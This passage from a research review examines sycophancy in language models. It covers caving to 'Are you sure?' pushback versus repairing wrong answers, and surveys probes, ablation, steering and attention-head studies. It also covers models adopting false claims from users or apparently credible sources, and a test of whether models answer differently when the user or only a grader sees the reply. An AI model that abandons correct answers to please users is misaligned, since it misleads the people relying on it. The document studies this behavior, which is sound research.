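To check how much this matters, Aamir and Bin Adil built a separate direction for each type of challenge, without matching the questions. Every pair of directions had a positive cosine, but some were only weakly similar, and in Qwen 7B the cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. The main direction therefore probably reflects something common to caving under different challenges, mixed with details of the prompts.

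### Ablating the direction

The researchers then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and repeated the conversations on questions they had not used to build the direction.

| Model | AUROC | Caving before ablation | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
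| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

In Qwen 7B, ablation reduced caving by about a quarter without making the model withdraw its answers more often. In Llama 8B, it had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen 7B. About 13% of Llama's replies fell into repetitive loops, equally often with and without ablation.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the better a direction predicts caving, the more likely ablating it is to have an effect. The evidence is thin. The result for Qwen 1.5B is consistent with no effect, but also with a reduction of 4.8 points, so it can't show that ablating the weaker direction does nothing. They have not yet run the ablation in Qwen 14B, and they didn't ablate a random direction in Qwen 7B as a control.

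Aamir and Bin Adil did not measure repair under ablation. They scored only questions that the model answered correctly at first both with and without the ablation, so there were no wrong answers to repair. The 4.8-point reduction could have come with a similar loss of repair or with no loss. The researchers already had conversations that began with wrong answers, so they could have tested this with the same direction.

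### Caving and repair in larger models

In Qwen, the ratio of caving to repair falls from 5.0 in the smallest model to 0.7 in the largest. Most of the change comes from repair, which rises from 3.6% to 22.9%, while caving falls only from 17.9% to 15.1%. Between the 1.5B and 14B models, however, caving halves while repair nearly triples.

If models differed only in a general tendency to yield, those that cave less should also repair less. Qwen models that cave less repair more, but repair also depends on knowledge. A model that swaps one wrong answer for another has yielded without repairing anything, and larger models are more likely to know the right answer when they reconsider. To separate yielding from knowledge, we would need to know how often each model replaced a wrong answer with any other answer, right or wrong.

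Pushback can lower accuracy on average even when a model caves and repairs at equal rates. Qwen 7B passed the initial screening on 381 of the 568 questions, or 67%. If it caves on 18.3% of right answers and repairs 19.4% of wrong ones, challenging every answer would lose about 12 right answers per 100 questions and gain about 6. Asking for a second look would be roughly neutral at this size, as Aamir and Bin Adil describe it, only if the model started with about as many wrong answers as right ones.

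### From the user's opinion to the model's answer

Two other studies trace how a user's stated opinion changes the model's answer. In most of their experiments, the user gives the opinion before the model answers, so these experiments test sycophantic agreement rather than caving.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models MMLU questions preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so some of the errors reflect ignorance rather than sycophancy.

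The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into answer probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, it showed that early layers favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. Around layers 16–19, the model began to favour the right answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer otherwise.

Wang and colleagues note that when the user gives an opinion, the model never forms a strong preference for the right answer. So, despite the paper's title, it doesn't seem to settle on the truth first and then override it.

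They also copied activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. In Llama, this reduced agreement with the user by 36% in one direction and raised it to 47% in the other. But they copied the activations at layer 32, the last layer, where the activation already nearly determines the answer, so the result gives little information about where the user's influence began.

Chen and colleagues, in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for that earlier stage. They used science questions from MMLU that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. They compared three versions of each question. The first was plain, and the second added the user's opinion. The third had no opinion but swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, so the model again had to change the letter it chose, but to stay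 correct.

The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered).

Here Δ is how strongly the model favours the letter it chose in the plain run over the one it chose in the altered run. In an invented example, if Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the run with the opinion and 1 after the copying, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

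When the letters had been swapped, copying had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B until layer 17. With the user's opinion in the prompt, copying began to have an effect around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer. The logit lens does not detect this information because it is not yet in the form of an answer.

A few attention heads in the early layers account for most of the agreement with the wrong opinion. Copying the outputs of four heads from the plain run cut this agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Copying ten heads cut it to 18.6% in Mistral 7B and 23.0% in Gemma 2 9B. These "opinion heads" contributed little to the change of letter in the swapped questions. Heads in later layers affected the answer in both cases, which suggests that they select an answer regardless of the reason for it.

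Chen and colleagues repeated the search in Llama with three other kinds of prompt: trivia questions without lettered options, conversations in which the user proposed another answer after the model had replied, and prompts in which the user's opinion described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Each time, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. The heads are therefore not just copying a letter or a word from the user's message.

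The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later layers then look up. Copying a late head's output into an unrelated question made the model noticeably more likely to give the answer from the original question. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth as much effect, as we would expect if that output makes sense only alongside the original prompt.

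### Opinions that are correct

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested cases where the user was right, but a pointer to the user's preferred answer could point to a correct answer just as easily as a wrong one. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the user says "No, it's Canberra", the correction probably reaches the last token through the same heads that would carry a false claim.

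The published ablation results can't rule out that removing an opinion head makes a model unresponsive to users' beliefs in general, including their corrections. Removing a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the user endorsed a wrong answer, and lowered it by no more than 6 points on plain questions. But the plain questions contain no opinion from the user, so a model that was unresponsive to users' beliefs would do well on both measures.

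To test this, researchers could take questions the model gets wrong, have the user supply the right answer, and replace the opinion heads' outputs with those from a run without the correction. If this reduced acceptance of the correction about as much as it reduces sycophantic agreement, the two behaviors would share this early stage. They could still differ later, since the heads may only pass on the user's claim while other parts of the model determine how much weight it gets.

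Wang and colleagues found little sign that the user's stated expertise affected agreement. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. But attributing the belief to someone else ("they believe") instead of the user ("I believe") lowered agreement by 13.6 points on average.

### Challenges that suggest no answer

The opinion heads are less important when the user only asks "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that just four of the ten most important early heads in Llama were the same for this challenge as for a stated opinion. Across all the early heads, effects under this challenge correlated at 0.27 with effects under a stated opinion, compared with 0.73 when the user objected and proposed another answer.

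Probes found information about the model's original, correct answer in several heads that mattered only for "Are you sure?" The researchers infer that these heads suppress that answer so that another can replace it, but the probe evidence is indirect. Mistral showed a similar difference between the two kinds of challenge. Gemma caved in only 12 usable cases, too few to analyse.

If the heads suppress whatever answer the model gave first, they would help it abandon wrong answers as well as right ones, and caving and repair would share a mechanism. If they respond only to right answers, they would contribute only to caving. Chen and colleagues included only conversations that began with a right answer, so their data fit both possibilities. Lee's experiments include both caving and repair, so they address this more directly.

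### Why the studies find different heads

The studies make different comparisons, and each comparison can reveal only certain kinds of head.

| Study | Conversations compared | What the user says | Main finding about heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* | Caved or held firm | Expresses doubt | Steering a few middle-layer heads reduces caving |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Caved or held firm on the same question | Objects in one of four ways | Few heads predict caving, and none do so in most of the smaller models |
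| Chen and colleagues | With or without a wrong opinion | Endorses a wrong answer | Removing early heads reduces agreement |
| Pandey | Wrong or right opinion | Endorses a wrong or a right answer | Removing heads that respond to falsehood increases agreement |

The results conflict most on Llama 3.2 3B. Steering the model's attention heads halved caving in the January study, but Aamir and Bin Adil found no head that predicted caving better than chance. Their best head had an AUROC of 0.650, just below the threshold of 0.655, which was adjusted for the number of heads they searched. They say their data can't settle the disagreement because the two teams used different prompts and read the activations at different tokens.

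Both results could be right. Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether the heads predict caving before the reply begins, whereas the steering affected the heads while the model was writing. Steering the model towards standing by its answer could work at that stage even if those heads don't normally determine whether it caves. In larger models, Aamir and Bin Adil's evidence on heads is also less negative than their conclusion suggests. In Qwen 7B, the best head scored 0.840 and 12 of the 784 heads passed the corrected threshold. The model failed the overall test because of a second threshold, which Aamir and Bin Adil consider unsuitable for heads.

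Pandey found heads with the opposite effect to the opinion heads. He selected heads that distinguished users who were wrong from users who were right and that also responded to false statements in general. In Gemma 2 2B, silencing them raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. These heads therefore seem to help keep the model from agreeing with false claims.

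Pandey's comparison probably picks out truthfulness, not the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without a wrong opinion, so their method could find both heads that carry the opinion and heads that detect that it is false. Removing a signal that the user is wrong should increase agreement, as it did for Pandey, but removing the heads Chen and colleagues found reduced it. The two studies have probably found different parts of the same process, with Chen and colleagues finding the part that brings in the user's answer and Pandey the part that marks it as false.

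Strengthening the signal that a claim is false, while leaving the opinion heads unchanged, could then reduce sycophancy without blocking corrections. This would help only when the model has already learned the right answer, since otherwise the signal might mark a valid correction as false. Pandey's comparison included users who were right, but his main measure was agreement with users who were wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how strengthening the signal would affect acceptance of valid corrections.

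Results from one model family may not apply to another. Ablation worked in Qwen 7B but not in Llama 8B, and Baez and colleagues found that factual and opinion sycophancy had similar directions in Gemma but distinct ones in Llama. To test whether caving and repair share a cause, researchers therefore need to measure both in the same model, with the same kind of challenge.

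## Caving and repair compared in the same models

Lee measured both caving and repair in Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, with their built-in thinking mode switched off, and in OLMo-2 7B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Whether the answer was right or wrong, the user objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

The model gives its first answer without reasoning. Lee supplies the opening words "The answer is (" and records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. After the objection, the model writes freely for up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens. Lee then adds "Final answer: (" and records the most likely letter again. In pilot runs, extracting the answer from the model's text often picked up options that it mentioned only while reasoning.

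Grading replies by their answer letter also separates apologies from changed answers. With the 1,024-token cap on MMLU, OLMo opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "I apologize", but it caved on only 19.7% of its right answers. Counting every concession as caving would have greatly overstated how often it caved.

### Short replies hide repair

Even a cap of 256 tokens cut off 83% of Qwen3 4B's replies, compared with 6% at 1,024 tokens. When the cap cuts a reply off, the recorded letter shows only which option the model favoured at that point in its reasoning.

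On MMLU, raising the cap on reply length from 96 to 1,024 tokens increased Qwen3 4B's repair rate from 12.3% to 43.2% and its caving rate from 8.4% to 13.6%. On ARC, repair rose from 21.3% to 49.6% and caving stayed at 3.6%. Across the four comparisons of a short and a long cap, repair rose by 6 to 31 points, while caving changed by −0.4 to +5.2 points. An evaluation that caps replies at a short length can therefore make pushback look useless or harmful when it would help a model that could finish its reply.

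Some of this gain may not come from the objection, though. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, then had up to 1,024 tokens to reason before the second. They might have repaired as many answers if the user had politely asked them to work through the question, but Lee did not test this.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same objection on 100 questions with objective answers. In one condition the models reasoned step by step, including before their first answer, and in the other they answered directly. The table gives their accuracy before and after the objection.

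| Model | Direct answers | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% → 75% | 88% → 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% → 55% | 55% → 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% → 35% | 52% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% → 52% | 51% → 42% |
| o3-mini | 82% → 89% | 79% → 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% → 54% | 72% → 74% |

With 100 questions, changes of a few points mean little, but Claude's loss of 28 points is too large to be noise. Lee is right that evaluations should let models finish, but reasoning doesn't guarantee that pushback will help.

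### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the caving rate and *c* the repair rate. Pushback turns a share *ak* of all answers from right to wrong and a share (1 − *a*)*c* from wrong to right, so accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

For Qwen3 4B on MMLU with the 1,024-token cap, *a* = 0.660, *c* = 0.432 and *k* = 0.136:

Δ = 0.340 × 0.432 − 0.660 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057.

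Out of 1,000 questions, the model repairs 147 answers and caves on 90, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even accuracy,

a\* = c / (c + k),

which is 76% in this example. Pushback raises accuracy when the model starts below this level and lowers it when the model starts above. The last column of the table applies the formula to each of Lee's runs.

| Model and data | Cap | First accuracy | Caving | Repair | Change (points) | Break-even accuracy |
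|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | −0.6 | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 59% |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 | 77% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 | 62% |
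| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 93% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 | 74% |

Only the three Qwen gains with the 1,024-token cap and the Qwen3 8B loss with the 96-token cap are statistically significant. OLMo's loss on ARC, for example, has a 95% interval from −4.8 to +2.4.

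The rule must give the right net effect once all three rates have been measured, so its success isn't evidence for any theory of the model, although Lee describes it as a prediction. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already published an equivalent formula. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, extends it to a model that reconsiders repeatedly. If *c* and *k* stay constant, the model's accuracy converges on *c*/(*c* + *k*), wherever it started. The models tested followed the predicted curve closely over five rounds, but the researchers repeated the question instead of objecting to the answer.

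Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how a model handles pushback. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), two models began with 131 and 133 right answers. After they were asked "Are you sure?", the first had 132 and the second had 67. The first had repaired ten wrong answers and caved on nine right ones, so its score barely changed even though 19 answers had switched between right and wrong. The second had repaired six and caved on 72.

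### A probe trained on repair

Lee then tested whether caving and repair share a signal inside the model. Lee trained a probe only on wrong answers, some kept and some repaired, and used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon, based on activations from just before the reply.

The next table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the model's confidence in its first answer. The last column shows how AUROC changes when the probe's score is used alongside confidence as a second predictor. Ranges cover the layers tested.

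| Model | Cap | Repair probe, scored on caving | Confidence alone | Change from adding the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 96 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.747 | +0.032 to +0.066 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,024 | 0.41–0.49 | 0.797 | −0.010 to +0.016 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.722 | +0.036 to +0.081 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,024 | 0.44–0.60 | 0.754 | −0.033 to +0.016 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.754 | +0.009 to +0.032 |
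| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.777 | −0.013 to −0.004 |

With short replies, the probe transferred in all three models and outperformed confidence as a predictor in most layers. Caving and repair therefore shared something beyond the probability of the chosen letter. What they shared may still have been doubt, because the activations could reflect doubt more accurately than a single probability does.

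With the 1,024-token cap, the probe did not significantly improve on confidence in any layer of any model. A shortage of examples can't explain this in Qwen3 4B, which repaired about 147 answers in that run and about 42 in the run with short replies. It may partly explain the result in OLMo, where Lee seems to have used 2,000 questions for the short replies and 500 for the long ones.

Caving could still be partly predicted from activations before the user objected, but no longer with probes trained on repair. In a separate analysis, Lee trained probes on caving itself, using activations from just before the first answer. For Qwen3 4B with the 1,024-token cap, adding such a probe to confidence raised the AUROC for predicting caving from 0.797 to 0.841.

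### Why Lee withdrew a high cosine

Lee had first compared a difference-in-means direction for caving with one for repair, and found a cosine of 0.785. This is weak evidence of a shared representation, because the cosine was still 0.6–0.9 when Lee shuffled the labels so that neither direction could represent anything about caving or repair. It stayed in that range even after Lee rescaled every coordinate to the same spread.

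This happens because the coordinates of an activation are strongly correlated. If two-dimensional activations vary a lot along the first axis and very little along the second, the averages of two randomly chosen groups will differ mainly along the first axis. One random split might give the difference (2, 0.1) and another (1.5, −0.2). Their cosine is 0.98, although both differences are due to chance. With other splits, the cosine could just as easily be close to −1. In Lee's data, its sign flipped between two runs that differed only in their labels.

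Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found a similar problem in Qwen3 14B. They built a direction against sycophancy from 128 pairs of activations, then rebuilt it 320 times after reversing a random selection of the pairs. If dᵢ is the difference for pair *i* and **u** is the original direction, scaled to length 1, the typical size of the cosine between a rebuilt direction and the original is about

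A = rms(dᵢ · **u**) / rms(|dᵢ|),

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out of this ratio, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. Here *A* was 0.61. About a quarter of the rebuilt directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for completely random directions.

The cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions therefore means little until researchers compare it with cosines from shuffled labels. Vennemeyer and colleagues reported near-identical early directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. That result needs the same comparison, although their classifier gave some independent evidence of a shared early stage.

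### Steering lowered caving and repair together

To steer the model, Lee took the average activation for right answers that the model kept, subtracted the average for right answers that it abandoned, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations from the challenge onward. In most tests, Lee had the model give its second answer without reasoning first, to save computing time.

Steering layer 18 of Qwen3 4B with a multiplier of 8 lowered caving from 6.1% to 0.0% and repair from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change, which the break-even rule explains. If the model got 66% of its first answers right, steering would save about 40 right answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 42 repairs.

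Lee then tried to separate the two effects by removing the component the direction shared with the equivalent direction for wrong answers and by adding a direction for changing wrong answers. Both attempts produced the same trade-off between caving and repair. Random directions of the same length had no consistent effect.

This suggests that caving and repair share a mechanism that controls whether the model changes its answer, but only for immediate answers. Steering could instead have made the model repeat its previous answer letter, which would lower both rates even if caving and repair normally had different causes.

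The other results were weaker. Steering had no effect in layers 24 and 28 of Qwen3 4B. In Qwen3 8B, the direction lowered caving at most from 4.8% to 3.2%, and random directions also moved caving and repair together. OLMo never changed its answer when it responded without reasoning, so Lee steered it while it wrote free-form replies of up to 256 tokens on 300 questions. The learned direction did no better than a random one.

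A developer might avoid the trade-off by steering the model to keep its answer only when that answer is probably right. Lee built gates that made this decision from the model's activations, and some versions also steered in the opposite direction when the answer was probably wrong. These gates raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3 4B and 1.0 in Qwen3 8B, while an oracle gate, which uses the answer key, raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points. Even the best learned gate, with an AUROC of 0.81, ranked a wrong answer above a right one in about a fifth of pairs. In Qwen3 4B, then, much of the difficulty is knowing when to steer, which a better steering direction would not solve.

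Prompts can produce a similar trade-off. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered caving from 9.1% to 3.8% and repair from 29.3% to 14.6%, averaged over three benchmarks. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised caving to 32.2% and repair to 48.7%. Fine-tuning on examples with both right and wrong first answers reduced caving and increased repair, so a trade-off under one kind of intervention need not appear under another.

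### Did reasoning separate the representations?

Lee concludes that, given room to reason, caving and repair "separate in behavior and in representation", but the evidence does not support the claim about representation. Up to the end of the challenge, the model processes the same conversation whatever the cap on reply length, so the probe reads the same activations. A longer reply cannot change those earlier activations. It can only change which answers the model later keeps, abandons or repairs, and therefore what the probe learns from those outcomes.

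A model with a single tendency to yield could produce this result. In short replies, it would repair a wrong answer mainly when it was already likely to drop that answer, while in long replies it might rework nearly every question and repair the ones it could solve. A probe trained on the long-reply repairs would then detect which questions the model could solve, instead of how likely it was to yield.

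When its answer is right, the model should hold firm on solvable questions. The probe would therefore tend to score kept answers above abandoned ones, giving an AUROC below 0.5. In Qwen3 4B, the AUROC was below 0.5 in every layer tested (0.41–0.49). The results for Qwen3 8B ranged from below to above 0.5, and those for OLMo stayed slightly above it, so this explanation may not apply equally to all three models.

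Caving and repair may still rely on separate mechanisms, but the transfer test can't establish that. Steering during full replies would be more informative because it could show whether an intervention that reduces caving still reduces repair when the model has enough tokens to reason. Lee reports no steering results with the 1,024-token cap.

### Sentences that change the outcome

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) shows how a reasoning model's reply can itself determine the answer. The study tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on conversations in which a user shares a worry, asks an ARC question and suggests a wrong answer. It included only questions that the model usually answered correctly in a neutral conversation.

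The researchers divided each model's reasoning into sentences and had the model complete it 20 times from each sentence boundary. The importance of sentence *k* is

Imp(s_k) = acc(s_1, ..., s_{k−1}) − acc(s_1, ..., s_k),

where acc is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. For example, if 18 of 20 completions are right without the sentence and 6 of 20 are right with it, its importance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

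In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which events are most common at tectonic plate boundaries. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model favours the right answer for four sentences. In the fifth, it mentions the destroyed village and leans towards the user's suggestion. The log-ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the user's suggestion falls from +5.4 to −2.4.

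Probes predicted these anchors with only 55–68% accuracy from the end of the prompt, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 73–78% by the end of the anchor sentence. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. But the prompt already contains some predictive information, especially in the smallest model, where accuracy was 68%. Part of the increase may also come from the words the model has written by then. In tests with a looser definition of an anchor, a classifier that used only the text did about as well as the activation probe in the 7B Qwen model and better than the probe in Falcon.

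In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic replies contained an anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. The researchers infer that sycophantic reasoning depends more on individual sentences. But some of this difference is automatic, because when a reply is likely to be right from the start, there is little room for any sentence to raise its accuracy by 50 points.

The number of anchors is also puzzling. The researchers report 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or about 17 for each sycophantic reply that contained any. Accuracy would have to recover repeatedly within a reply for that many sentences to each lower it by at least 50 points. The model graded its own completions, and grading errors may have exaggerated the swings.

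Even so, the method helps explain why Lee's probe could stop working with longer replies. The same activations at the end of the prompt can lead to different answers, depending on which sentences the model writes next. Lee's models always chose the most likely next token, so the conversation determined the whole reply, but a linear probe may still be unable to predict the outcome of many steps of reasoning.

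Feng and colleagues also decoded answer preferences from the intermediate activations of three open models at ten points in the reasoning. The preference for the user's answer was often visible before the first word, but it changed during reasoning. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the model's preference moved back towards the answer it had given without the user's suggestion.

The written reasoning does not always determine the final answer, though. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged right answers up to eight times. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3 32B changed to a wrong answer in 12.0% of conversations with its thinking mode on and 30.1% with it off. But in about half of the conversations where it changed with thinking on, its reasoning still reached the right answer the first time it changed to a wrong one. In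 one case, the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C after being asked "Are you sure?" and then answered D. A full account of caving may therefore need to explain both how the reasoning changes and how the model turns its reasoning into an answer.

### An objection that supplies no correction

The user in Lee's study supplied no answer, reason or source, so the experiment measured rethinking, not acceptance of a supplied correction. A model may be able to do one without the other. If it has never learned Australia's capital, it may fail to repair "Sydney" when asked "Are you sure?" but accept "Canberra" when the user supplies it. Another model might work out the right answer when challenged but reject it when a user supplies it. Chen and colleagues' results on attention heads also suggest that the mechanisms partly differ, so a link between caving and repair after an empty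 objection may not extend to corrections that contain the answer.

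## Removing the weights behind sycophancy and testing the response to reliable sources

Shapira and colleagues first varied who endorsed a wrong answer and how well supported the answer seemed. They then removed the weights behind sycophantic agreement from two smaller models and tested whether those models still accepted corrections from reliable sources.

### The same false claim from different sources

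The behavioural experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They used Llama 3.3 70B to choose the most plausible wrong option.

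Different prompts attributed the same wrong option to the user ("I believe the answer is ..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another condition, the model called a lookup tool, which returned that wrong option.

The models adopted false answers from every kind of source, but more often from apparently credible sources than from the user. Results from the lookup tool were especially influential. When the user only reported that a tool had returned the answer, most models adopted it nearly as often, so the apparent evidence seems to matter more than whether it comes directly from the tool or through the user.

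The models still adopted an unsupported claim more often from the user than from a friend or stranger. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they replaced "I believe" with "they believe". *BASIL* (2025) counts only the extra shift in belief when an opinion comes from the user instead of another agent as sycophancy, so a model that is equally gullible with everyone would not count as sycophantic.

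The researchers also had a professor endorse one wrong option and the user endorse another, then swapped the two options to cancel any preference between them. When the models changed their answers, they chose the option endorsed by the professor, the more credible source, more often than the user's.

### How much should a source count?

Models also adopted an answer more often when the prompt gave its source a better record, with stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. We can calculate how much such a record should matter. Suppose a question has K options and the source is right with probability r, otherwise choosing at random among the wrong options. It names a given option with probability r if that option is right and (1 − r)/(K − 1) if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, hearing the source name the option should multiply its odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

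(K − 1)r / (1 − r).

With ten options and a source that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 81. An option that the model first gave a probability of 1% should rise to 45%, but one that it gave 0.1% should rise to only about 7.5%. Moving towards a false answer can therefore be reasonable. How far the model should move depends on the probability it first gave that answer, so adoption rates alone don't show whether it gave the source too much weight.

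In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared models with this standard more directly. They told three small reasoning models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was right, and sampled 200 to 500 replies per question and condition to estimate how this changed the option's log-odds. The professor had the most influence, while the friend and the dog had almost equal influence.

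On questions where the friend's suggestion changed a model's answer a lot, the dog's usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 between the two shifts. This supports the idea of a general susceptibility to suggestions, although none of the suggestions came from the user.

The models used information about a source's reliability poorly. On four-option questions, raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase its effect by 5.89 log-odds units. The actual increase was 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the option the source named even when told the source was never right. They also moved about 0.44 units on average towards an option endorsed by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

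The direction of the claim mattered much more than the source's reliability. When a professor said that an option was not the answer, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. These small models seem to respond mainly to whether the prompt supports or rejects an option, and only weakly to how reliable the source is. Shapira and colleagues' larger models distinguish between sources, but their results do not show that they give each source the right weight.

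### Whether it matters who sees the answer

If a model agrees with users by adjusting each reply to please its audience, it should agree less when the user won't see the answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said the score depended only on factual correctness.

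The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This could also have resulted from the models ignoring the instructions, so the researchers checked that the models understood who would receive the reply. They also added a task in which the best choice depended on the audience. In one version, the word RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. Other versions made SAFE the better choice for both audiences, to detect models that chose RELAY whenever the user would receive the reply, regardless of the points.

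The result is evidence against models adjusting their answers to please whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence about why models learned to defer, because training that rewards agreement could create a habit that persists when nobody is there to approve. The instructions in both conditions also ruled out any reward for approval, so the experiment doesn't show how the models behave when the user's approval counts.

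### Models that resist users also resist sources

A low rate of sycophantic agreement could mean that a model distinguishes good claims from bad ones, or that it rarely changes its answer. To find out which, the researchers added questions that a model had initially answered incorrectly. In these, the user or a credible source endorsed the right option. These questions made up half of the next comparison.

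| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would accept 50% of answers in both columns. Opus 5 accepted 27% of answers from credible sources, so it accepted at most 54% of their right answers. Sonnet 5 accepted 98%, including at least 96% of their wrong answers. Opus 5 would do much better on an ordinary test of sycophancy, partly because it is harder to persuade of anything.

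The pattern across models could arise because models that are surer of their answers resist both users and sources, so the researchers also compared each model before and after interventions meant to reduce sycophancy. They used two system prompts and, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, activation steering. Interventions that lowered adoption of the user's answers also lowered adoption of the source's answers. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight models.

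These correlations don't measure how much useful updating the interventions remove. Suppose three interventions lower adoption of users' answers by 10, 20 and 40 points and adoption of sources' answers by 1, 2 and 4 points. The correlation would be perfect, but almost all the updating from sources would remain.

Some of the link also has an innocent explanation. Apart from the tool results, the source claims appear in the user's message, so the model has only the user's word that a professor said anything. One system prompt tells the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, and a model that follows it should also become more doubtful about what the professor reportedly said. The low rate for Opus 5 may reflect reasonable doubt about sources it cannot check. The researchers could separate trust in the user from trust in the source by supplying more of the corrections through tools or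 verified documents.

### How the pruning works

The behavioural results suggest a link but can't show whether the two behaviours use the same parts of a model. To test this, Shapira and colleagues used pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. Their method comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used it to find weights that support harmful replies.

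The method starts with a pruning set of 512 conversations in which the model gave in to a user's unsupported objection. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and from ARC-Challenge. The user suggested a wrong option in half of the conversations and only doubted the right one in the other half. The objection came in the first message in half of the conversations and after the model's answer in the rest. None of the conversations included an expert, textbook or other reliable source.

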